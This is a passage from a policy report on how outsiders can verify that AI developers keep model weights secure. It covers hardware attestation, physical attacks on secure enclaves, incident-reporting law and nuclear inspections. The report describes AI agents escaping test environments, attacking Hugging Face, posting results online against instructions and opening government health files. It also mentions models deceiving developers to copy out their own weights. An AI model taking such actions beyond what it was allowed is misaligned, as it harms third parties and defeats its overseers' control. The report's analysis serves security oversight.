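Supervising such a tester is difficult because its authorised work also looks like an attack. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of what models legitimately do in these tests. Semafor reported that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, although Irregular argues that some tests are unrealistic without that access. Northmoor could let a model attack a sealed copy of its systems that holds a dummy model. People could then try the attacking model's routes on the live network. The sealed copy would leave out the cloud providers' staff, the suppliers and the guards, whom a state would also try to exploit.

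## Hardware evidence of where weights are held and used

Some chips support *hardware attestation*, in which the chip signs a statement about its hardware and the software it is running. Someone can check the statement remotely without trusting the data centre's administrators. If Northmoor used attestation, an assessor could test the claim that only approved software on approved servers can read the weights. This would add to the evidence from red teams, which can show what attackers were able to do during a few months, and from auditors, who rely mostly on records that the developer supplies.

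### How hardware attestation works

Northmoor would store its weights encrypted at Cloud A and give a server the key only after checking what the server was running. The steps are roughly these:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip. NVIDIA fuses one into its latest GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing for AI) at the factory and never exposes it to software, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.
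2. When the server starts, it measures its software by calculating a *hash* of each program before running it. A hash is a short number worked out from the contents of a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different hash.
3. The chip signs a report that lists the hashes and certain settings, such as whether debugging tools are off. The checker normally supplies a random number to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
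4. The checker confirms that a genuine chip signed the report and compares the hashes with published or agreed values.
5. If everything matches, a key server releases the key to the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how the key that decrypts the weights is kept secret on its way to the server. The protected software creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in the signed report. The key server uses that public key to encrypt the key to the weights, and only the software that made the pair can decrypt it.

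If an engineer adds a line of code that copies the weights to a disk, the hash changes and the server never gets the key. This check works the same way every time, whereas Northmoor's human approvers might approve the 1,200th request of the year without checking it carefully.

### Protecting weights while a server uses them

A server has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so they also need protection in memory, which confidential computing provides. Intel's version for processors is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that both encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others). An administrator at Cloud A who controls the physical computer would see only scrambled data.

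Both the CPU and the GPUs need protection. The model runs on the GPUs, and NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out that protecting only the GPU isn't enough, because the program that feeds it runs on the CPU and handles the weights in readable form. Northmoor's model is too big for one GPU. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can protect up to eight GPUs together and encrypt the links between them.

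This protection slows models only slightly if engineers configure it well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on one machine with the protection on and off. Models answered requests 1% to 3% more slowly when the software was well configured, but 30% to 40% more slowly with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company. NVIDIA, which also has a commercial interest, measured losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on a newer GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) traces nearly all of the loss to moving data between the processor and the GPU, where protected transfers must run one at a time; the GPU's own arithmetic hardly slows down.

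Northmoor would need about 14 more servers to make up for a 5% loss across its 260 rented ones, and 140 more to make up for a 35% loss. These figures are for answering requests. Training a frontier model involves constant traffic among thousands of GPUs, so the loss there could be quite different.

### What Northmoor's assessor could check

The key server's log would be the assessor's best new source of evidence, because it records every machine that received the key. If the log listed 263 machines and Northmoor rented only 260, the assessor would ask about the other three. The assessor could also alter the approved software slightly, start a machine with it, and confirm that the key server refused to release the key. The assessor could then repeat the test using the approved software with debugging turned on, since debugging tools can read memory.

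On the rented servers, confidential computing would also change who can reach the weights. Of the 350 people the assessor counted earlier, the 40 with permission to read the file would get only an encrypted copy, and the 75 administrators would see only encrypted memory. The 85 engineers who release software couldn't run a new version until someone approved its hash. The assessor could then focus on whoever approves the hashes or runs the key server, and on the 140 people with physical access.

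### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report is good evidence that a genuine chip started certain software with certain settings, but not that Northmoor has no other copy of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training and backups out of their design, and note that an insecure backup could defeat it. They describe two ways to deal with the readable copy that training normally leaves behind. The developer can train on well-defended servers and then destroy that copy, but outsiders have to trust that nobody kept another. Or it can train inside a protected environment, so that even its own staff never hold readable weights. The second option provides much stronger evidence, but researchers who wanted to study or change the model could do so only through approved software.

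The report also doesn't show that the software is free of flaws. If an approved program has a bug that leaks the weights, its hash still matches and the report is still valid. NVIDIA says the check typically happens once, at start-up, so it won't detect a hacker who takes over the program a week later. And if Northmoor fixes a flaw but leaves the earlier version on the approved list, a thief can start that version, get the key with a valid report, and then exploit the flaw.

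No one can tell from a hash who read the code or decided to trust it. An auditor can read the source code, but the server runs a compiled version, and someone who broke into the build system could have added code the auditor never saw. The best remedy is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. The auditor compiles the code independently and compares the resulting file's hash with the one in the report.

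The key server may be the easiest target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a thief who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the policy on who may decrypt them. The thief doesn't need to attack the protected servers. A developer can avoid this by running the key server on its own machines, though it then has to make that server secure. It can also put the key server inside the protected environment, which RAND's report effectively requires for SL4 and SL5. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator and flawed code inside the protected machine among the dangers that NVIDIA's design doesn't cover.

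### Systems that use it

The best-documented system is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the phone checks a server before sending it anything. Apple records the hash of every version of the server software in a public log that it can add to but can't secretly edit. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software in the log can read it. Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days for researchers to examine, and to pay them for important findings. The server software has no remote login or general-purpose logging, so Apple's engineers can't look at requests even during an outage.

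In June 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists three hardware layers: NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google also wrote open-source software for the host machines, so outsiders can inspect that layer too. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during the summer preview.

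All of this protects users' data. Apple's five requirements don't include keeping its model weights secret. Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models, has a similar purpose, according to *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025). The encrypted version of Model Vault, which the Canadian developer Cohere introduced in September 2026, also has a similar purpose. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the software so that independent auditors can confirm it doesn't record or leak customers' data.

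Apple's approach is convincing partly because the user's phone holds the secret and won't send it to a server that fails the check. With weights, the developer already has the secret. It also writes the software, approves the hashes and runs the key server, so it could approve a version that leaks the weights and no outsider could block it. Publishing a log of approved hashes would help, because the developer couldn't later deny having approved one. Giving an outsider a veto would help more. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) mentions exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run independent key servers. Northmoor's key servers could require agreement from both Northmoor and an assessor before releasing the key, though an outage at the assessor's office could then stop Northmoor from starting new servers.

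Anthropic published that post alongside its joint paper with Pattern Labs (now Irregular). Anthropic's design does cover weights. Because some AI chips don't fully support confidential computing, Anthropic proposes a small trusted program, the *loader*, which runs on a separate virtual machine. The loader decrypts the weights, passes them to the AI chip and never releases them. It runs only code that several engineers have reviewed. The rest of the system can change often without affecting security, so an auditor has much less code to read. Anthropic said in June 2025 that it was working on such a system but was still at an early stage.

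NVIDIA has published a similar design for developers that want to run private models on their customers' machines. The weights arrive encrypted, and the customer's staff can use the model but cannot read the weights. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that ties weights to approved hardware. The standard's public demonstration used made-up evidence instead of reports from real chips (Pogorelec 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

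| System | Meant to protect | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users' data | A log of software hashes and the published software |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Customers' data | Technical documents; software to follow |
| Anthropic's loader | Weights and users' data | A design and an account of early work |
| NVIDIA's design for customers' machines | Weights and customers' data | A design |
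| Weight Custody Manifest | Weights | A proposed standard and a demonstration without real chips |

No frontier developer appears to have published signed reports or software hashes that would let outsiders check where its main models' weights are decrypted during training or use. The systems with the best public evidence protect data, while most of those meant to protect weights are still designs. One forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, argues that the same environment could protect both, so a developer that built one for privacy would already have much of what it needed to protect its weights.

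### Attacks by someone who can touch the server

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected environments of current Intel and AMD server processors. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker needs physical access to put a device between the processor and its memory and study the encrypted traffic. The researchers built their device for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. SC Media noted that an earlier attack, WireTap, worked on servers with an older type of memory.

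Besides reading data from the machine in front of them, the researchers extracted the secret keys that sign hardware reports, which let them forge reports. They ran unprotected GPU jobs that still passed NVIDIA's checks. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they also forged an Intel report full of meaningless hashes, and it verified at Intel's highest level of trust. If a thief filled in the approved hashes instead, Northmoor's key server would send the key to an ordinary computer and log the release as normal.

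AMD confirmed in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because it never designed SEV-SNP to resist physical attacks. Intel takes the same position, and according to a forum post, a software update couldn't repair the part of the chip that encrypts memory. NVIDIA and Cohere also list physical attacks among the remaining risks.

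This position is reasonable for most customers, who mainly worry about hackers on the internet or other tenants of the same cloud. It is much less reassuring for a developer that has promised to keep its weights from the cloud provider's staff. Northmoor's promise covers any one technician at Cloud A, and a technician can open a server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list protection against physical attacks among RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5, so a developer that relied on these processors would need another source of that protection.

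The dispute over whether staff at Anthropic's cloud providers could take its weights depends partly on whether they can physically reach the servers. Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that it would rely for the time being on its providers to secure the buildings and the software that separates virtual machines. Hardware reports can be strong evidence that weights are protected from a provider's administrator who works from a desk, but they are weak evidence of protection from a manager who can send someone into the server room.

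Apple does plan for physical attackers. When it manufactures its own servers, it photographs each one's components in detail before sealing the server and arming a tamper switch. When the servers arrive at its data centres, several Apple teams check them again while an outside observer watches. For Google's sites, Apple keeps a permanent list of every machine in the system, so a signing key taken from a second-hand server shouldn't be accepted. The most sensitive components also need confirmation from the chips of at least two independent companies, so a forger would have to defeat both. This helps less if the suspect is Google, which designed one of the chips.

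Apple spreads requests across its servers so that someone who breaks into one sees only a small share of requests and can't choose whose they are. This defence doesn't protect weights, because each of Northmoor's servers holds the whole model and a thief needs to break into only one.

Northmoor could still copy the rest. It could release keys only to the 260 machines on its list, keep those machines in locked cages with cameras that Cloud A's managers don't control, and have the assessor open a few machines at random to look for added devices. The hardware report would then be one piece of evidence among several, and its value would depend on who had had physical access to the machine.

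### Hardware built to hold weights

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among priorities in AI security and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. The module would be a device designed from the start to guard weights, whereas today's processors and GPUs are general-purpose products with protection added. It might erase its keys if someone opened it.

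A GPU repeatedly reads a large part of the weights as it produces text, so a separate vault that sent them on request would be too slow and would expose them in transit. The vault would probably have to enclose the GPU and its memory as well. This would make the hardware harder to cool and repair, and a false alarm could destroy an expensive machine.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a related idea called FlexHEG, in which a secure processor would sit next to the AI chip and control, for example, which other chips the AI chip could communicate with. An enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

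Such hardware could also enforce rules about how the weights are used. Anthropic suggests that its loader might one day limit how much data leaves a server that holds readable weights, or refuse to run the model without a safety system's signature. An outsider could then read the loader's code to confirm that it contained the limit, and use the hardware report to confirm that the server had started with that code.

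### Proving custody to a rival

Governments that signed an agreement on AI would want this kind of evidence from people they don't trust at all. Scher and Thiergart ask how countries such as the United States and China could each confirm that the other was complying. One country might want to test the other's model but not be allowed to see the weights. The two could agree on a testing program and run it in a protected environment that would reveal only the results. They could also compare hashes of the weights to confirm that the tested model was the one in use.

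A hash of the weights on a machine would be evidence of which weights it was using, but it couldn't show that they were the only copy, because every copy has the same hash. Inspectors can't detect copying the way they detect missing nuclear material, because the original weights stay in place.

The country giving the evidence would also own the building and the chips, so it would have all the physical access that the TEE.fail researchers needed, with far more money and time. Scher and Thiergart, writing before that attack, doubted that existing chips were secure enough against states. They warned that a country that extracted a chip's private key could also fake the chip's location.

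Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access for inspectors can often make up for weak technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, install cameras and return to check that no chips had left. They could also limit the connections out of the building. To monitor every copy of a model in use, Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights well enough to keep them inside one data centre, which inspectors then watch closely. Most of the methods they survey would need years of development first. Some would also need a data centre that both sides trusted, which rivals may find hard to agree on.

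When a developer owns its data centres, it controls the chips that produce the evidence, so an assessor faces a milder version of this problem. Northmoor has less reason to cheat than a hostile state and fewer people to help it. The assessor could still pick servers without warning and inspect them in person before accepting their reports.

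## Breach and incident reports as a check on security claims

An incident report is evidence that someone has found a way to reach the weights, while audits, trial attacks and hardware reports are checks on whether a thief could reach them.

Outsiders learn about a theft from breach and incident reports only if someone detects the theft, the developer decides that it must report it, the report is truthful, and it reaches somebody who can use it. If any of these steps fails, outsiders hear nothing, just as they would if there had been no theft.

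### When the law requires a report

These are the main rules that might apply to a developer that loses its weights:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Five days after the developer becomes aware | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Nothing required |
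| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident", defined by the harm it causes | "Without undue delay" | The same | Nothing required |
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, that "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 |
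| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority | Anonymous yearly summary from 2028 |
| US securities rule of 2023 | An incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The report itself |
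| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | A substantial incident at a company the rule covers | 72 hours, once the final rule is in force | CISA | Anonymous summaries |

California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents," but AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, counts the theft of model weights as one only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. If a thief copies a model and never uses it, the developer has nothing to report. If someone later used the copy to hurt people, the duty to report would begin then, provided the developer found out that the model was its own.

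The law's reporting rules are stricter for models than for people who steal weights. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer could therefore have to report a model that used deception to copy out its own weights, even if no one had yet been hurt.

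New York's legislature first passed a broader bill than California's. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered theft, accidental release or escape of the weights whenever this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment (published by the New York State Senate) that replaced this with California's condition about injury. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it will receive reports of the same small set of incidents sooner.

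A high reporting threshold would help keep serious reports from getting lost among trivial ones, which matters because California has one AI science adviser to review developers' risk assessments, according to Transformer. But requiring developers to report thefts of frontier weights would probably add few reports, since such thefts should be rare and are fairly easy to define.

The incident-reporting rules in the EU's Code of Practice, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cover any access to the weights, or transfer of them from secure storage, by "the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". They apply even if nobody was harmed, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving it.

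A developer could still argue that it doesn't have to report a theft of weights. The Code gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of weights might count as serious harm to property, but the Act doesn't list it explicitly. The Code also refers to whether "the involvement of their model" led to the breach, which is an odd way to describe the theft of the model itself. A regulator would probably reject this argument, because the Code explicitly mentions theft of weights.

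CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer following the Code is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, could also require companies to report a theft that injures nobody, because a substantial loss of confidentiality can make an incident reportable. Congress left CISA to decide which companies the law covers. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026. Whether a developer must report a theft under CIRCIA depends on whether the final rule is in force and covers that developer.

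### Developers with shareholders

Of the six rules, only the securities rule makes the company's own report public. A company listed in the United States must describe the nature, scope and timing of a "material" incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. It can leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and the US Attorney General can allow it to delay disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

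Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. It was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company were already listed. The rule doesn't bind private companies, and OpenAI was private when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

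If someone stole Anthropic's best commercial model, investors would certainly want to know. They might not care about the theft of a research version without guardrails, which earns no money but could be more dangerous if stolen. A company as large as Microsoft could also argue that one model is a small part of its business. The reporting deadline runs from when the company decides that an incident is material, so a slow investigation postpones the report, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay.

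Going public has already forced Anthropic to disclose some information about its security. *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the company delayed the initial training of a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against weight theft. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up development time for security. It also suggests that Anthropic considered its existing protection inadequate for the new model, though outsiders can't tell what was missing.

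The filing's general warnings are less informative. Anthropic warned that state hackers, employees or people hired under false identities could get at its models and other secrets, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. That would be true of almost any AI developer, including one whose secrets had already been stolen. But a company takes a legal risk if it describes a known breach as only a possibility. In 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC accused it of calling such risks hypothetical when it knew that intruders had taken gigabytes of its data. A listed developer's silence is therefore slightly better evidence than a private developer's that it knows of no theft, but it is not evidence against thefts the developer hasn't noticed.

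### A theft at Northmoor

Suppose an intruder copies a compressed version of Northmoor's model from the backup at Cloud B on 3 March 2026. On 20 May, Cloud B warns Northmoor about strange logins. On Monday 1 June, Northmoor confirms that 500 gigabytes were taken. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt.

Northmoor doesn't have to tell California about the theft, and wouldn't have to tell New York even if the RAISE Act were already in force. If it has signed the EU's Code, it must tell the AI Office by 6 June, or by 25 May if Cloud B's warning was enough to make it suspect a theft of weights. If it is a listed company and decides on 8 June that the theft is material, it must tell the public by 12 June, 101 days after the theft, but if it is private, the public may never find out.

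### How recent incidents came to light

None of the following incidents was a theft of weights, but they show how detection and reporting work in practice at frontier developers.

Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but decided against a public announcement because nobody had stolen information about customers or partners. They also thought the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they didn't inform the FBI. OpenAI had detected the breach, but its decision not to report it kept outsiders from learning of it for more than a year.

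The attack on Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

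The victim told the public about the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the attackers, which suggests that OpenAI was monitoring that test environment poorly. OpenAI might still have noticed if the agents had sent out a model's weights, since a file of several terabytes can involve far more traffic than an attack. But until OpenAI had explained how the agents got out, an assessor would have had little reason to rely on a lack of alarms from that environment.

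Neither company seems to have had a duty under state law to report the attack. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold as saying that it wouldn't qualify under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The same week, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had hacked its way onto the internet and posted test results on the code-sharing site GitHub against instructions. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, the company had celebrated the model's success in mathematics without mentioning the problem.

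In another case, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. To judge such a delay, an outsider needs to know when the developer found out, because the delay could come from weak monitoring or from managers who knew about the incident and waited to report it.

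Other developers had delays too. Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins four months after they happened. Anthropic's filing says the test sessions in which its models reached outside systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times, so nobody was watching closely enough to stop them sooner.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, publishes yearly figures on the break-ins it investigates. In the 2025 edition, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 11 days, and 57% of victims first learned of the break-in from someone outside the company. In some of those cases, the attacker told them by demanding a ransom.

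Spies have no reason to reveal their breaches. In September 2025, Google's researchers described a campaign linked to China against American law firms, software providers and technology companies, in which the intruders had stayed hidden for an average of 393 days. That average is too low as an estimate for all intruders, because it leaves out the ones nobody has found.

At Northmoor, a thief who stayed under the traffic limit would need 25 days to take the full model. If Northmoor found the thief after 11 days, it would have lost less than half of the model. In 393 days, the thief could take the whole model more than 15 times.

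A developer that discovers an incident late may also have lost the evidence of it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the European Commission's concern that companies often lose or overwrite the relevant records before they learn of an incident. If Northmoor keeps its traffic logs for six months and discovers an intruder who arrived a year ago, it may never know whether the weights left. It could truthfully announce that it had "no evidence" of a theft. An assessor should consider how long the developer keeps its logs when judging such an announcement.

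The publicly known leaks are a biased sample, because the public learned of those from Meta and Mistral only when someone posted the files online.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would detect half of all thefts, judge half of those reportable, and truthfully report 90% of those, and that half of the reports would reach the public. Outsiders would then hear about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 of all thefts, or about 11%. By Bayes' rule, a year without a public report would lower an estimated 10% chance of theft only to about 9%.

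Because the four chances multiply, a very low chance at any one step makes the overall chance very low. California's law does not require a report on the ground of injury when a theft injures nobody, so outsiders learn nothing from the absence of such a report, even if the developer's monitoring is perfect. California's first yearly summary could truthfully list no incidents even if thieves had copied every frontier model in the state that year without injuring anyone.

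### Protecting firms that report

Developers have some good reasons to report breaches confidentially. A public account of how a thief got in would help the next thief if the developer hadn't yet fixed the weakness. A company that expects bad headlines and lawsuits may also search less thoroughly for breaches, or persuade itself that they were minor. Better monitoring also produces more reports, so a customer who counted incidents would favour the developer that noticed the fewest.

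US aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by letting pilots report their own mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, except for accidents and crimes.

CIRCIA protects companies in a comparable way. The government can't penalise a company based solely on its report, and nobody can use the report as evidence against it in court. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal notes that it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. Such protection should cover reporting but not the security failure itself, so that a careless developer can't escape the consequences of a theft by reporting it.

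Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn from incident reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its yearly summary will omit developers' names, so a customer can't use it to judge Northmoor and would have to rely on the company to disclose a theft. The state can share the reports with the federal government, which may be able to act on them.

Secret reports are also harder to check for omissions. An employee may be the only person who knows that a report left something out, so protection for whistleblowers is important. Mitch and colleagues include incident reporting and audits in all three of their compliance regimes, but only the strictest adds whistleblower protection. SB 53 provides for reports from employees as well as from developers.

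Giving different readers different details would resolve much of the conflict. A government body with technical staff could receive the full account within days. After the developer had fixed the weakness, the public could learn the company's name, whether any weights had left the system boundary, and the dates when the breach began, when the developer noticed it, and when the government learned of it. Those dates would help a thief very little, and customers could use them to compare developers.

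An assessor can test a developer's incident reporting without waiting for a real theft. When a red team copies a dummy model out of the company, the few managers who know about the exercise can let staff escalate the alert as if it were real. The assessor can then see how long the alert takes to reach the person who decides about reporting, and whether that person decides to report it. The managers step in before a false report goes out. The assessor can also compare the developer's official list of incidents with the security team's everyday records. If engineers spent a weekend in April shutting an intruder out of the backup system but the official list shows no incidents for April, the lack of reports that month was not evidence of good security.

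## Lessons from inspections of classified facilities and nuclear material

Frontier developers mostly choose which outsiders examine their security. American companies that hold government secrets or run nuclear reactors have much less choice, because the government can inspect them and can withdraw their permission to do the work. Both systems have run for decades, so they are useful evidence of what compulsory inspection can achieve and how it can fail.

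### Companies that hold government secrets

A private company needs a *facility clearance* before it can see classified information. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains how the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants most of these clearances and checks the companies that hold them.

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) looks at who owns a company that will handle secrets. If a foreign investor could use its shares or board seats in a way that might expose secrets, the company has to accept limits, such as letting American trustees vote the investor's shares. Employees who will handle secrets need background checks. The company then runs its own security programme, inspects itself, and reports violations and suspicious approaches to DCSA.

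DCSA also aims to review each facility, in person or remotely, every 12 months if it stores secrets or operates under foreign-ownership limits, and every 18 months otherwise. Reviewers give one of five ratings, from "superior" to "unsatisfactory". After an unsatisfactory rating, they must complete another review within 30 days. DCSA can also invalidate a clearance, which stops the company from getting new classified work until it fixes the problem, or revoke the clearance.

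An ownership check would also be useful for AI developers. Suppose a foreign government's investment fund owns 15% of Northmoor and appoints one of the company's directors. The director has no login, so an access review wouldn't list them, and a red team wouldn't think to imitate them. But they might be able to press managers to open an office, hire a supplier or choose a data centre that suits that government.

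DCSA oversees far more companies than it can review on time, with about 480 staff for more than 12,500 facilities. In the 2023 financial year, 9,611 facilities were due for a review, and DCSA completed 3,618 reviews. In 2025 it completed 4,634 and recorded 815 security violations. Contractors reported most of these themselves, typically after classified information had turned up on an unclassified system. At the end of that year, companies still had 1,032 known weaknesses to fix. About 42% concerned procedures and training, and 11% information system security.

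DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is delayed, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses. The delay itself seems to contribute to this increase. The agency tries to visit the most sensitive sites first, so the increase probably isn't just due to riskier companies waiting longer.

GAO also held 12 discussion groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff. In eight groups, staff said that visits were critical, and one person estimated that they found 90% of problems that way. In six groups, staff complained of poor self-inspections, including some that companies had "pencil whipped" (ticked the boxes without looking). When one reviewer asked a five-person company about its programme for detecting disloyal insiders, the company replied that its employees looked at each other. These complaints are specific enough to take seriously, although people whose job is visiting companies have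 a reason to say that visits are valuable.

### Nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors and the few fuel plants that handle bomb-grade uranium. It sets a *design basis threat*, which describes the attackers that every plant must be able to defeat. The public version includes well-trained armed attackers, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but the NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers and their weapons secret. RAND's classes of attacker could serve the same purpose for AI, but developers currently choose for themselves which class to defend against.

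The nuclear rules don't require a plant to defend itself against an attack by a foreign government, because that is the US government's job. A regulator who copied this rule for AI would not require developers to defend against the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

Some NRC inspectors, called resident inspectors, work at the plants full time. Others visit to check particular subjects, such as guards or computer security. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* reports that even reactors with no problems get thousands of hours of inspection. For 2025, the NRC put 90 of the 95 reactors in its top category for safety and security and the other five in the second. But many hours don't guarantee good inspections. The NRC inspector general's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program* found that the guidance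 for cyber inspections was unclear.

The NRC also stages mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises. A trained team with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to cause a serious accident, while the plant's guards try to stop it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required an exercise at each plant every three years. The plant knows the date in advance, partly because other guards must protect the site during the exercise. The exercise therefore doesn't show whether guards would be alert on an ordinary night.

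In 2023 the NRC carried out 184 security inspections, 18 of them force-on-force, according to Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024). The trade magazine POWER reported that guards failed to protect their targets in one of 23 exercises in 2014. That is about 4%, but with so few exercises the true rate could have been as high as about 19% (95% confidence, treating the exercises as a random sample). A plant that fails must add temporary protection, such as extra guards, until it fixes the weakness. In serious cases, the NRC can fine the owner or suspend its licence.

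By law, the NRC must send Congress the results of these exercises every year in unclassified form, with a classified version if needed (NRC 2026). The public, unclassified version, *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, combines results from many sites, so readers can learn how often guards lose the exercises without learning which plants have weak security.

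The NRC is now giving up running the exercises. After a presidential order to reform the agency, its senior staff used *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) to ask the commissioners to approve changes to the inspection program. According to Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish news report, the NRC will run the exercises until 2028, and then the plants will run them while the NRC observes.

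Edward Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the new exercises to professional wrestling, because a plant's managers and staff would stage the whole fight. The NRC replied that plants already have strong security and that conflicts of interest would matter much less once the exercises were used for training rather than graded pass or fail. The second point is true in a way, since nobody needs to rig an exercise that can't be failed, but such an exercise also can't assure outsiders that the guards would win.

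The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has undone nearly all the security oversight it added after 2001. The agency is also losing people. FedScoop reports in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* that the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs, and that one commissioner told Congress the most experienced staff had left. Anyone relying on government inspections of an AI developer would need to check that the inspections were still as strict as when the regime began.

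### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't secretly divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. A country and its plant operators may both be hiding a diversion, so the IAEA can't rely on their records alone.

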